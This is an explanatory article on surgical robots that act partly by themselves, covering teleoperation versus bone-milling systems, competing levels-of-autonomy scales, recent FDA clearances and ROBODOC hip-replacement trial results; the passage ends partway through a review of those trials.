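# Robots that operate on people: levels of autonomy, consent and supervision

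## What does it mean for a robot to act on the body by itself?

A surgical robot is a computer-controlled machine that holds, positions or moves an instrument in or on a patient's body. Surgeons have used such machines since the 1980s. Most of what hospitals call robotic surgery is teleoperation, in which a surgeon controls every movement of the robot from a console. Far fewer machines carry out part of a procedure themselves. With these, a clinician plans the task, starts it and watches while the machine mills bone, drills for an implant or harvests hair.

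*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) identified 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023 by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, and 42 of them operate only under the surgeon's continuous control. A count of models understates how common this kind of control is, because one teleoperated system, the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive, dominates the field. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) reports almost 7,000 installed da Vinci units and more than 10 million procedures.

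### Two operations

In a keyhole operation, such as the removal of a prostate, the surgeon works through a few small incisions. With a da Vinci robot, the surgeon sits at a console, watches a three-dimensional picture from a camera inside the patient and moves the hand controls. A cart at the bedside has three or four hinged arms that hold the camera and the instruments. FDA's page *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* describes this layout. The instruments reproduce the surgeon's hand movements, which Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues call "transparent teleoperation" in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*. The computer can scale a large hand movement down to a small one and filter out tremor, but it never starts a movement itself.

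A surgeon-controlled robot can improve a great deal without becoming more independent. For years, surgeons' most common complaint was that they could not feel the tissue through the controls. In September 2026, Intuitive announced European certification for da Vinci 5 instruments that transmit push and pull forces back to the surgeon's hands (Intuitive, 2026). With these instruments, the surgeon has more information but still makes every cut.

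In a knee replacement, the surgeon removes the worn ends of the thigh bone and shin bone and shapes what remains to fit an implant, usually with an oscillating saw. With Think Surgical's TSolution One, a robot arm does the shaping with a milling cutter while the surgeon stands by with an override button.

Many "robotic" knee replacements fall between these two cases. *Alignment options and robotics in total knee arthroplasty* separates active systems like the TSolution One from semi-active ones, in which the surgeon makes the cuts, guiding the arm throughout, and the arm resists any movement outside the planned zone. A patient who hears only that "a robot" will do the knee cannot tell which type the surgeon means.

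### The knee, step by step

In *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty*, Liow, Chin and colleagues (2017), surgeons in Singapore, describe the whole sequence for the TSolution One. The sequence follows the order common to most robots that act by themselves: plan, register, execute.

**Scan.** The patient has a CT scan of the leg, in slices less than 3 mm thick, and staff load the images into a planning workstation. People do all of this, but all the data the robot later uses about the knee's shape comes from these images.

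The surgeon spends 15 to 20 minutes planning the operation, a step the Singapore team calls virtual surgery. The surgeon chooses the type and size of implant and fits it to a three-dimensional model of the bones, aiming for a straight line from hip through knee to ankle. Lee and colleagues instead describe the robot as generating the patient-specific plan. The software and the surgeon clearly each do part of the planning, and how much of it one attributes to each affects the robot's grade on the numbered scales of autonomy in use.

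The surgeon approves the final plan, which then goes to the robot. This is the last point when anyone can change the plan without any disadvantage to the patient.

**Registration** matches the robot's plan, which is based on a scan, to the patient's actual knee. The surgeon opens the joint, puts pins into both bones and connects them rigidly to the robot. The surgeon then chooses a series of anatomical landmarks and touches them with a probe, and the computer matches their positions to the scan. If the match is wrong, the robot will cut very precisely in the wrong place. *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?* (Park, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), a study from Seoul, describes a separate check with a newer milling robot, the CUVIS-Joint, in which the surgeon confirms that the real and virtual knees agree before docking the patient's knee to the robot.

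**Cutting.** The surgeon activates the robot, which makes all the planned cuts in both bones under a stream of cooling water. It cannot tell one kind of tissue from another, so if a ligament lies in the cutter's path, the surgeon must hold it aside or stop the machine. The Singapore surgeons also needed an employee of the manufacturer on site to control the robot and correct errors in its positioning.

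**Checking.** The surgeon fits trial components, tests how the joint moves and how tight the ligaments are, and only then cements the final implant.

### Four functions

An international technical report on medical electrical equipment, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, offers a tidier way to describe who does what. As Nagy and Haidegger explain, it splits the work into four functions: generating the options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. A human or a computer can perform each of them, or the two can share it. Applied to the two operations, the scheme gives this:

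| Function | Keyhole surgery with a da Vinci | Knee replacement with a TSolution One |
|---|---|---|
| Generating options | Surgeon | Surgeon, with planning software |
| Selecting one | Surgeon | Surgeon |
| Executing it | Surgeon, through the robot's arms | Robot |
| Monitoring the result | Surgeon | Robot for bone position and its own working range; surgeon for soft tissue and everything else |

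For robots now in use on patients, acting "by itself" means roughly that execution is the only part of the task handed over entirely to the machine. This still changes the surgeon's job. A surgeon who makes a cut monitors it without trying, because eye and hand are already on the task. When the robot makes the cut, monitoring becomes a separate duty called supervision, in which the surgeon watches the robot and has the authority and the means to stop it.

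*The robotic PIANO*, a review of human factors in robotic surgery, offers an alternative to the four-way split. It divides the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. This version makes explicit that a machine may take over observing, or interpreting the observations, long before it touches anything.

### Automatic and autonomous

Engineers also distinguish automatic machines from autonomous ones, though in ordinary speech both act by themselves. Attanasio and colleagues base the distinction on planning. An automatic system behaves predictably and can make small corrections for outside conditions, but it fails if they vary too much. An autonomous system copes with large changes by making a new plan, which requires some knowledge of the domain it works in.

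By this test the TSolution One is largely automatic while it cuts, even though Liow and colleagues call it "active-autonomous". It mills a fixed shape inside a fixed space. If the knee lies outside the cutter's reach, the robot cannot work out another approach, and the team has to reposition the leg or finish by hand. The Singapore surgeons abandoned the robot in 10% of their patients. The CUVIS-Joint is more flexible because the plan can change during the operation, once the soft tissues have been tested, but the arm then follows the revised plan as literally as it would have followed the first.

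Research systems are moving past this. *ArthroCut* (2026) presents a robot for cutting knee bone that learns how to act from several streams of information and adapts as the cut proceeds. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) describes the trade-off in its survey of soft-tissue work, where researchers choose model-based control for predictability and safety, and learned control for adaptability.

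A surgeon's approval covers less when the robot can change its plan during the operation. If the machine is automatic, a surgeon who approves the plan has approved the cuts, more or less to the millimetre. If it replans as it goes, the surgeon has approved only a goal and a general way of reaching it. The surgeon can then no longer judge each movement by comparing it with the plan, because a departure might be a fault or might be what the designers intended. Supervision is meant to be a safeguard, but it gets harder as the robot becomes more capable.

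### The body as a workplace

Bone was the first tissue that robots operated on by themselves because it keeps its shape during surgery. *Use of Computer Navigation in Orthopedic Oncology* explains that once the surgeon has made the incision and begun to handle the tissues, the soft ones deform and only the bone still matches the scan. Bone also stays where a clamp holds it, so a robot can work from a scan taken days earlier.

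The liver is hard for a robot to track. It has no bony landmarks and few surface features, it moves with the diaphragm and the heart, and it changes shape when the surgeon inflates the abdomen with gas to make room. *Comparison of manual and semi-automatic registration in augmented reality image-guided liver surgery* reports that motion and deformation alone contributed about 7.5 mm to the error of one guidance system. An error of that size is a nuisance for a surgeon steering by eye, but it could be disastrous if a robot is cutting to a plan near a large blood vessel.

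Surgery also changes the anatomy as it proceeds. Soft tissue is attached to neighbouring organs, and *Intuition-guided Reinforcement Learning for Soft Tissue Manipulation with Unknown Constraints* points out that pulling and cutting change those attachments, so a model that was right before the first cut may be wrong after it. The review *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* compares anatomy to the road in self-driving, but anatomy differs from one patient to the next, shifts as the gut moves, and includes separate organs that can have similar textures. Nagy and Haidegger rank surgical environments by such difficulties on a five-step scale, with rigid bone in the middle and living tissue that moves and changes its structure at the top. Their example of the most complex kind of task is stopping acute bleeding, where the operator must understand the anatomy and foresee what will happen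 next.

A robot's errors on the body can also be permanent. A factory can scrap a badly milled part, but bone that the cutter has removed is gone. In an August 2026 presentation, FDA official Heather Agler listed the risk that a machine may execute an error before the user can interrupt it (Agler (2026), in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*). Pressing a stop button at that point can prevent further errors but cannot undo the first.

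The patient has the most at stake but can seldom help oversee the robot. Attanasio and colleagues note that in surgery the surgeon is the robot's user and the patient, often sedated, is its target, while in rehabilitation robotics the patient is frequently both. A sedated patient cannot flinch, object or ask for the robot to be stopped, so they must express any wishes about it before the operation, and someone else must have the power to stop it.

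### A short history

Bone-milling robots are older than the da Vinci. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* begins its timeline in 1985, when surgeons used an industrial arm, the PUMA 200, for brain biopsies. ROBODOC, the first robot in orthopaedic surgery, followed in 1992. It prepared the thigh bone for hip implants, and its makers renamed it TSolution One in 2014. AESOP, which Lee and colleagues count as the first surgical robot to receive FDA clearance, arrived in 1993. It held the camera in keyhole surgery and moved it on a spoken command or the press of a pedal, but did no cutting. Intuitive added a surgeon's console and two instrument arms in a 1997 system, and the da Vinci reached the US market in 2000. A rival, ZEUS, disappeared after Intuitive merged with its maker in 2003. From then on, the public thought of surgical robots as teleoperated, while milling robots remained in use in a small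 part of orthopaedics.

### Why the US regulator avoids the word "robot"

The FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices". FDA's *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015), a discussion paper for a public workshop, explains why, though it did not set formal policy. It uses the standard definition of a robot as a programmable mechanism "with a degree of autonomy", and argues that keyhole systems are not robots because the surgeon guides every task, which leaves them no autonomy. The agency's page for patients also says that such a device "cannot perform surgery without direct human control".

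For the da Vinci this is accurate and useful, since it tells patients who is operating on them. The term causes confusion when people apply it to every machine in the operating theatre. Lee and colleagues read it to mean that no cleared system has any autonomy, and they object that robots which plan and mill bone no longer fit that description. The 2015 paper, however, denied only that any robot on the market performed *minimally invasive* tasks autonomously. FDA's product categories also separate the two kinds of machine. Its entry for keyhole systems describes the arms as "controlled by a qualified surgeon", while its entry for hip-replacement robots, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *Orthopedic Computer Controlled Surgical System*, refers to the "execution of surgical movements with robotically controlled end effectors under user supervision".

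The FDA's classifiers used "controlled" in one entry and "supervised" in the other, so they had seen the difference, whatever the general label implied. By 2026, FDA officials were openly acknowledging it. Agler's presentation listed robotic surgical systems "with autonomous assistance features" among its examples of autonomous devices. One product she showed, Moon Surgical's Maestro, moves the camera, as AESOP did, but follows the surgeon's chosen instrument without waiting for a command.

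## How are levels of autonomy defined, and do the scales agree?

Moon Surgical's camera arm and Think Surgical's bone cutter both move without a hand on them, but the surgeon delegates more to the cutter. Researchers usually describe such differences with a level of autonomy from 0 to 5, based on how much of a procedure the robot plans and carries out itself. Several of these scales are in use, and their similar level names make it easy to miss how often they disagree.

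### The 2017 scale

Most later work starts from *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017), a two-page editorial in *Science Robotics* that grew out of a meeting in Washington the year before. Engineers had already defined levels of automation for cars, but nobody had done so for medical robots. The editorial offered six levels as "one possible framework" to start a discussion.

| Level | What the robot does | Example |
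|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Follows the user's commands | A teleoperated robot, including one that scales down the surgeon's movements |
| 1: robot assistance | Guides or restrains a movement while the human keeps continuous control | A knee-surgery arm that resists leaving the planned zone |
| 2: task autonomy | Carries out a specific task that a human has started | Stitching along a line the surgeon has indicated |
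| 3: conditional autonomy | Generates strategies for a task; a human selects or approves one | A powered artificial leg that senses what its wearer wants to do and adjusts |
| 4: high autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" operating under a senior surgeon (hypothetical) |
| 5: full autonomy | Performs an entire operation with no human | A "robotic surgeon", which the editorial called science fiction |

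The clearest boundary is between Levels 1 and 2, where the surgeon's control changes from continuous to discrete. The surgeon steers a Level 1 robot throughout, but gives a Level 2 robot an instruction, then watches and intervenes if necessary. Levels 2 and 3 differ in who does the planning. A surgeon decides where a Level 2 robot puts its stitches, while a Level 3 robot proposes a strategy and waits for approval.

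Level 3 is the most loosely defined. Yang and colleagues add that a Level 3 surgical robot can perform a task "without close oversight", and their example is the artificial leg, whose wearer does not approve each step beforehand. The definition combines two conditions, that the machine proposes the plan and that the human can stop watching closely. A robot can easily meet only one of them, and later writers differ on which one they keep.

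### Three variants

Lee and colleagues wrote their version, Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR), for surgery alone and refined it with feedback from surgeons. They define each level by who generates, selects, executes and monitors the surgical actions.

In LASR, Level 0 means that there is no robot, so teleoperation moves up to Level 1, alongside arms that constrain the surgeon's hand. A Level 2 robot runs preprogrammed actions but cannot work out the settings, so the surgeon supplies them. A Level 3 robot works out the settings from data such as a scan, proposes strategies for the particular patient, and carries out the one the surgeon approves. It also monitors the surgical site and updates its strategies as it goes.

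At Level 4 the robot picks the best plan itself, but the surgeon must approve it. Lee and colleagues say that such a robot may ask for help when its uncertainty exceeds the limits of guaranteed safety. They also say that it must be able to finish the procedure if the surgeon never steps in, which is not easy to reconcile with the first condition. A Level 5 robot needs neither approval nor help.

The change at the bottom of the scale causes a lot of confusion. Attanasio and colleagues put most commercial platforms at Level 0, and *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* also lists surgeon-controlled robots there, but Lee and colleagues put most cleared robots at Level 1. A reader comparing Attanasio's levels with Lee's might think the field had advanced by a level, when the two groups had only numbered teleoperation differently.

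The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes safety standards for electrical equipment, introduced the four functions to medical devices in its 2017 technical report *Medical electrical equipment* (IEC/TR 60601-4-1). The committee started with an existing definition from robotics, under which autonomy means doing an intended job based on what the machine senses, without human intervention, but thought this definition might need refining. The report treats autonomy as a matter of degree and does not set a single scale. Manufacturers can estimate the degree by a descriptive, a binary or a weighted method, the last of which considers each of the four functions separately.

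The IEC committee had hoped that autonomy would distinguish medical robots from other equipment, but found that many ordinary devices already had some autonomy. Its worked examples include a robot that reshapes bone, a teleoperated surgical robot and an automated external defibrillator, which is not a robot. The committee recommends caution with the word "autonomous", which it reserves for full autonomy.

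Chinzei (2019), in *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77*, points out that the IEC report gives no way to convert results from one method to another. Two manufacturers could grade the same machine by different methods and get results that can't be compared. The report is guidance rather than a requirement, and IEC rules it out as a basis for test procedures. A working group has drafted a replacement, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment*, which changes "degree" to "level" in the title and extends the guidance to medical software.

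Dentistry got its own scale in June 2026 with *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026). It covers software as well as robots, so its lower levels include programs that only give advice. At Level 1, a program highlights something on an X-ray. At Level 2, it recommends a diagnosis or drafts a treatment plan, which the dentist must approve. Systems first act at Level 3, where they carry out a predefined task after the dentist has started it. Level 4 systems run workflows of several steps and refer exceptions to a clinician. The example of Level 5 is a hypothetical mobile unit that diagnoses and treats simple problems in remote places.

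On Yang and colleagues' scale, therefore, the robot starts to act by itself at Level 2, while on Shujaat's it cannot do so until Level 3. The scales also classify implant robots differently as a result. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, a 2026 review, uses Yang's 2017 scale and places current machines at Levels 1 and 2, including those that drill the jaw themselves. Shujaat gives robotic implant systems as an example of Level 3.

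Shujaat's more useful addition is the Clinical Operating Domain, adapted from self-driving cars, whose makers define the conditions in which the automation may drive. The domain defines the conditions in which evidence supports using a system. These include the setting, the type of patient, the procedure, the available imaging, the contraindications, and how long a mistake stays reversible. For an implant robot, the domain would list the permitted implant sites, the validated kinds of scan, the eligible patients, and the safeguards for interrupting the robot before it drills. Children might fall outside a domain drawn up for adults, because their jaws are still growing and they are more likely to move.

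### One milling robot, three possible levels

The level assigned to the TSolution One, the knee robot with the milling cutter, depends on the criterion used. Lee and colleagues put it at Level 3. *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026), a proposal for operating rooms that learn from their own data, calls active bone milling "a level-4 action on tissue". Both describe much the same sequence, in which the surgeon approves a plan and the robot then removes the bone under supervision, but they disagree about which part of it should determine the level.

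Gumbs and colleagues put a procedure at Level 4 when the machine, rather than the surgeon's hand, changes the tissue, even if the machine follows a fixed program. Laser eye surgery qualifies because the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then cut the flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. Radiosurgery in the brain also qualifies, though Lee and colleagues left it out of their review because it needs no incision.

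This criterion cannot separate Level 4 from Level 2, because the stitching robot that Yang and colleagues put at Level 2 also changes tissue by itself. Gumbs and colleagues describe Levels 2 to 4 as increasing degrees of autonomous action under supervision, but do not explain why milling belongs at Level 4.

Lee and colleagues give more weight to who plans the procedure. In their account, the robot reaches Level 3 because the planning software designs a procedure for the patient's anatomy. If the surgeon, who uses that software to choose and fit the implant, counts as the planner instead, the same robot is at Level 2.

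Planning cannot be the only criterion in LASR either. Think Surgical's TMINI, a robotic tool for knee surgery, also follows a three-dimensional plan drawn from a CT scan, yet Lee and colleagues put it at Level 2. The surgeon holds the TMINI while it compensates for hand movements.

The remaining criterion is how much the robot adapts during the cut. Attanasio and colleagues expect a Level 3 robot to plan a task and update the plan while carrying it out, and the LASR definition of Level 3 also mentions updating. The TSolution One mills the shape it was given, so on a strict reading it doesn't meet the definition of Level 3, where Lee and colleagues placed it. The ARTAS iX, a hair-harvesting robot that they also put at Level 3, fits better because it tracks individual hair follicles and adjusts when the patient moves.

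| Criterion | The TSolution One in use | Level this points to |
|---|---|---|
| Who cuts? | The robot | At least 2; Gumbs and colleagues say 4 |
| Who plans? | The surgeon, with planning software | 2 if the surgeon gets the credit, 3 if the software does |
| Does the plan adapt during the cut? | No | 2 |
| Who finishes if the robot cannot? | The surgeon | Below 4 |

Classifying the TSolution One, a milling robot, as Level 4 is hard to justify. Yang and colleagues reserve that level for robots that make medical decisions, which the TSolution One does not. Lee and colleagues require a Level 4 robot to be able to finish without help, which the TSolution One sometimes cannot do. Whether it belongs at Level 2 or Level 3 depends on how much of the plan one credits to the software.

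Gumbs and colleagues still have a point about familiar machines. Surgeons and patients accepted programmed devices that alter tissue long before anyone debated autonomous surgery, and the word "programmed" makes it easy to overlook how much those devices do. *The Advances in Computer Vision That Are Enabling More Autonomous Actions* would count even simpler equipment, because it calls an action autonomous if the device interprets sensor data before deciding whether to go ahead. One powered surgical stapler qualifies because it measures tissue thickness and will not fire if the tissue is too thick. Another does not qualify because it simply fires when the surgeon activates it.

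Gumbs and colleagues put the pacemaker at Level 5 "in all but name" because it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician involved. But Level 5 in LASR means handling a whole operation, including the preparation, and a pacemaker controls only the heart's rhythm. Shujaat's operating domain resolves most of this conflict, because a pacemaker has full autonomy within a tiny domain, while a robotic surgeon would need it across an enormous one.

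Definitions also change as authors copy them. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review, restates LASR but omits the robot's plan from Level 3, so the level means only that a machine performs entire tasks under oversight. It then describes the cleared Level 3 systems as capable of tasks such as suturing and handling tissue. The three robots that Lee and colleagues put at that level mill bone, position a guide for prostate biopsy needles and harvest hair. A chest surgeon relying on the review would think that regulators had already cleared robots that suture by themselves.

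### What a single number leaves out

Much of this disagreement comes from reducing several facts to one number. If each of the four IEC functions is performed entirely by a person or entirely by a machine, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible arrangements, so a six-level scale has to combine many of them. Shared functions, such as planning a knee replacement, add more arrangements.

Wang, Bai and Ren (2026), in *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery*, show how much a fuller description adds. They place their proposed assistant at "LoA 2-3", a range that could also cover the TSolution One, and then go through the functions:

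- **Generating:** the assistant works out small movements from the surgeon's stated intention and the camera picture.
- **Monitoring:** it keeps track of the tissue, the tools and its own uncertainty.
- **Executing:** it makes limited movements, which the surgeon can override at any time.
- **Selecting:** the surgeon chooses the task, and the assistant chooses only among small movements within limits approved beforehand.

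The milling robot cuts far more at a stretch but makes no such choices. Its supervisor has to notice a cut in the wrong place, while the assistant's supervisor also has to judge whether each choice is sensible. Surveys of the field leave out the same information. *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery* found 30 studies of Level 2 systems among 129. Thirteen of them used AI for planning and eight used it to control the robot.

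A level also describes a task better than a machine. Lee and colleagues grade each robot by its most autonomous capability, so a single automated function can raise the grade of the whole device. They place the CorPath GRX, a robot for procedures inside blood vessels, at Level 2 because it has a set of automated movements, although the operator controls it with a joystick. A patient who hears "Level 2" cannot tell whether the robot will do anything by itself in their procedure.

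Shujaat instead grades each function separately. Within a single implant workflow, the software that outlines the anatomy on a scan may be at Level 2 while the robot that guides the drill is at Level 3. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats autonomy as "bounded" and "task-specific", and attributes it to the clinician, software and robot working together.

The IEC report warns that a higher degree of autonomy does not necessarily mean a higher risk, nor a lower degree a lower one. Chinzei counts this among the report's most important messages, and reading the level as a measure of danger is the most serious mistake in interpreting the scales. Automation can make a procedure more consistent and react faster than a person, but it can also leave the operator with a poor grasp of what is happening. IEC cites the airline industry, which often added automation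 to reduce risk and later found that the automation had contributed to fatal accidents.

Shujaat's table shows how easily risk and autonomy get mixed up. It rates the relative risk of Level 3 as "moderate", with implant robots as the example, and that of Level 4 as "high", with software that plans and prepares orthodontic aligners as the example. But a dentist can replace a badly designed aligner and cannot put drilled bone back. Shujaat does warn that risk is partly independent of autonomy and depends on how invasive and reversible the procedure is, and this warning is more reliable than the table's risk column.

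Nagy and Haidegger try to improve the scale by adding two more, one for the difficulty of the surroundings and one for the difficulty of the task, an idea they adapted from a US framework for uncrewed vehicles. A robot that stitches a silicone model and one that stitches a living bowel might both be at Level 2, but they would score very differently on surroundings. The added scales make laboratory results easier to compare, but they still leave out the harm a failure would do, since a simple task in easy surroundings can be right next to a major nerve.

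### The case for keeping levels

Lee and colleagues accept that levels of autonomy do not fully classify risk, but defend them on practical grounds. Someone has to decide who is responsible when a task is automated, what extra training surgeons need, and who checks that software that learns keeps working well. A shared scale would let medical societies and regulators settle these questions for each level instead of for every product.

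It would also give regulators a fixed standard for judging how much a robot has changed. Most surgical robots reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Over several generations, small changes can add up to a very different machine. If those changes move the robot to a new level of autonomy, the regulator has a reason to ask for clinical evidence.

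Shujaat has the most detailed proposal for such duties. Developers would first test advisory software on existing records and check how readily clinicians defer to it. Before a system acts on patients, it would run in "shadow mode", producing outputs that do not affect care. Level 3 would call for clinical studies that count interruptions and measure the supervisor's workload, and Level 4 for evidence on long-term results and monitoring after the product is in use. The clinician alone would be accountable at Level 2, but responsibility would be shared at Level 3. For the highest levels, Yang and colleagues suggest that the FDA might certify the robot's design while the medical profession licensed the robot, much as it licenses surgeons.

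This defence works best for duties that follow from the human's changed role. A surgeon who watches a robot cut needs different training from one who guides it, whatever the tissue, and a level can record that change. The defence works less well for deciding how much evidence to require for a robot, because that should depend heavily on what happens when the robot fails.

Attaching duties to levels also makes disagreements between scales more dangerous. A dental clinic might read in the implant review that its drilling robot is at Level 2, then look up Level 2 in Shujaat's checklist. It would read there that such a system cannot carry out a clinical action by itself and that the clinician alone is primarily accountable. Those statements are correct for Level 2 on Shujaat's scale but don't apply to the clinic's robot.

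A rule for "Level 3" robots therefore has to specify the scale, the task and the operating domain. For many duties, it would be simpler to leave out the number and describe the situation. For example, a rule could require anyone supervising a robot that cuts bone by itself to be able to finish the operation by hand.

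## Which surgical robots already act by themselves on patients, and with what results?

Robots have carried out parts of operations by themselves since the early 1990s, but few models do so. Lee and colleagues searched FDA's databases and found 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. They classified 42 as Level 1, where the surgeon controls every movement. Four were Level 2, three were Level 3, and none were Level 4 or 5.

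| Robot | Level | First US clearance | What it does by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senhance | 2 | 2017 | Moves the camera in keyhole surgery |
| CorPath GRX | 2 | 2012 | Makes set movements that help steer instruments inside blood vessels |
| AquaBeam | 2 | 2017 | Removes prostate tissue with a waterjet |
| TMINI | 2 | 2023 | Corrects for movements of the surgeon's hand in knee surgery |
| iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0 | 3 | 2011 | Proposes a prostate biopsy plan and positions the needle guide |
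| TSolution One | 3 | 2015 | Mills bone for hip and knee implants |
| ARTAS iX | 3 | 2011 | Harvests hair follicles |

Of these seven, only the AquaBeam, the TSolution One and the ARTAS iX remove tissue without a surgeon's hand guiding the instrument. Under this stricter test, 3 of the 49 robots operate on patients by themselves, and they are not the same three that Lee and colleagues classified as Level 3.

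Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data: all three at Level 3, three of the four at Level 2, and 13 of the 42 at Level 1. The more autonomous robots were more likely to have been tested on patients, which is mildly reassuring. But Lee and colleagues recorded only whether such data existed and did not judge their quality.

### What FDA has cleared since 2023

The best-known new surgical robots are teleoperated. The FDA has cleared Medtronic's Hugo and CMR Surgical's Versius Plus (Alexander, 2025, *CMR, Medtronic secure FDA nod for robotic surgical systems*). In July 2026, Johnson & Johnson received US authorisation for Ottava, a robot integrated with the operating table, for procedures such as gastric sleeves and appendix removals (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Johnson & Johnson’s robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization*). All three compete with the da Vinci and, like it, leave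 the surgeon in control of the instruments.

Monogram's knee-replacement robot, which works from a CT scan, belongs with the bone-milling robots or close to them. FDA cleared it in March 2025, and Zimmer Biomet acquired Monogram the same year. Zimmer Biomet (2025) calls the robot "semi-autonomous", a term that does not correspond to a level on any of the usual scales. The company also wants a later product to be the first "fully autonomous" robot sold in orthopaedics.

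Moon Surgical's Maestro has more limited autonomy. Its clearance documents describe two motorised arms that hold the camera and instruments during keyhole surgery. Normally an arm moves only when the surgeon pushes on the instrument, and holds still when the surgeon lets go. In automatic mode, the surgeon chooses an instrument for the system to follow. Software then finds that instrument in the video, and the arm moves the camera to keep it centred without further commands. If the system detects a fault, brakes lock the arms.

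FDA (2025) based its June 2025 clearance on bench and software tests. For example, Moon Surgical checked whether the software could recognise instruments in videos that included brands absent from its training data, and whether the emergency stop worked. The company did no new tests with users, arguing that the main change, a wireless connection for exporting data, did not affect them. FDA also agreed to a plan that lets Moon Surgical retrain the software to recognise more instruments without applying again.

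Salas Parra and Pechman, writing for a society of keyhole surgeons, mention a 30-patient trial that the company announced. But they describe arms that the surgeon moves by hand and locks in place, so the trial is weak evidence about a camera that moves itself. A mistake by such a camera is also less serious than one by a cutting robot. If the camera follows the wrong instrument, the surgeon briefly loses the view and can pull it back.

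It is hard to say how much the total has grown, because the two counts probably don't cover the same machines. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, but Lee and colleagues had already counted 49, using their own definition and a search that began in 2015. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, still lists the same three robots at Level 3 and none above it in clinical use, but it relies on Lee's count and so may have missed later arrivals.

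FDA clearly expects more surgical robots that act by themselves. On 2 and 3 December 2026 it held a public workshop on robots with autonomous or remote functions, which it had announced as a way to learn from users and manufacturers (FDA, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities*, 2026). Agler also lists "automated vascular access", in which a machine places a needle in a blood vessel, among her examples of autonomy, but she names no product or result. The additions since 2023 are only a knee robot and a better camera holder, and most new surgical robots still do nothing unless the surgeon controls them by hand.

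### Milling the thigh bone

Bone milling has the longest record and the most informative trials. Most of these trials tested ROBODOC, the TSolution One's predecessor, in hip replacement. The stem of an artificial hip sits in a cavity inside the thigh bone. In a conventional operation, the surgeon shapes that cavity with hand rasps, which can crack the bone. A poor fit can leave the stem tilted or the legs unequal in length.

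With ROBODOC, the surgeon used a planning computer called ORTHODOC to choose the implant and its position, then exposed the bone and fixed the leg in a rigid holder. The robot then milled the cavity but did not decide its shape. In almost all the trials, the surgeon still fitted the cup conventionally.

By the early 2000s robot-assisted hip replacement was common in Europe, although nobody had shown that patients did better with it. *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement* (Honl, Dierk and colleagues, 2003) reports a trial at a German hospital that randomly assigned 154 patients, 74 to the robot and 80 to surgery by hand, and followed them for two years.

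| Outcome | ROBODOC | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average operating time | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Average difference in leg length | 0.18 cm | 0.96 cm |
| Average tilt of the stem | 0.34° | 0.84° |
| Patients whose hip dislocated | 11 of 61 (18%) | 3 of 80 (4%) |
| Repeat surgery for dislocation or a pronounced limp | 8 of 61 (13%) | 0 of 78 |

The robot was more accurate, as its makers had promised. Its patients also scored better on some measures of hip function in the first year, but this difference had disappeared by two years. Far more patients in the robot group dislocated their new hip, and eight patients in that group needed another operation. In all of these repeat operations, surgeons found a torn tendon of the gluteus medius, a muscle that steadies the pelvis during walking. Honl and colleagues thought the muscle damage explained the dislocations, and concluded that the technology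 needed more development before widespread use.

The robot's column in the table covers only 61 of the 74 patients assigned to robotic surgery, because the system failed in the other 13 operations (18%) and the surgeons finished by hand. Leaving those 13 out weakens the comparison, since the remaining 61 are no longer a random group. But even if none of the 13 had a dislocation, the rate among all 74 would be 15% (11 patients), still about four times the rate in the other group.

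A likelier explanation is how the surgeons reached the bone. Honl's team went in from the front and side of the hip, close to the gluteus medius. Most of the other ROBODOC trials went in from behind and had better results. The leg holder may also have contributed. *No functional impairment after Robodoc total hip arthroplasty* describes how it keeps the leg turned outwards and pulled across the body, which could strain the muscles on the side of the hip.

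To test this, the same study used motion-capture cameras to compare how 25 ROBODOC patients, 25 patients who had conventional surgery and 40 healthy volunteers walked. Six months after surgery, neither group of patients walked normally, and hip movement to the side did not differ significantly between them. This makes it unlikely that the robot harms the muscles of most patients. Serious damage in a few patients could still go unnoticed in a group of 25, and in Honl's trial only about one in six patients operated on with the robot had a dislocation.

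Other trials found advantages. *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty* summarises a Japanese trial of 156 hips in which five women in the hand-rasping group suffered a fractured thigh bone during surgery, significantly more than in the robot group. *Evidence for robots* cites a trial of 71 patients in which ROBODOC caused fewer severe embolic events. In these events, material from the operation enters the bloodstream and can block vessels.

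*Clinical, functional, and radiological outcomes of robotic assisted versus conventional total hip* (Ruangsomboon et al., 2024) pooled eight reports of randomised trials, seven of them using ROBODOC. Two of the eight were later follow-ups of earlier trials, so the reports cover fewer than eight separate groups of patients. The one report that didn't use ROBODOC tested the TRex-RS, a newer Chinese robot that also prepares the pelvis for the cup, but followed patients for only a month.

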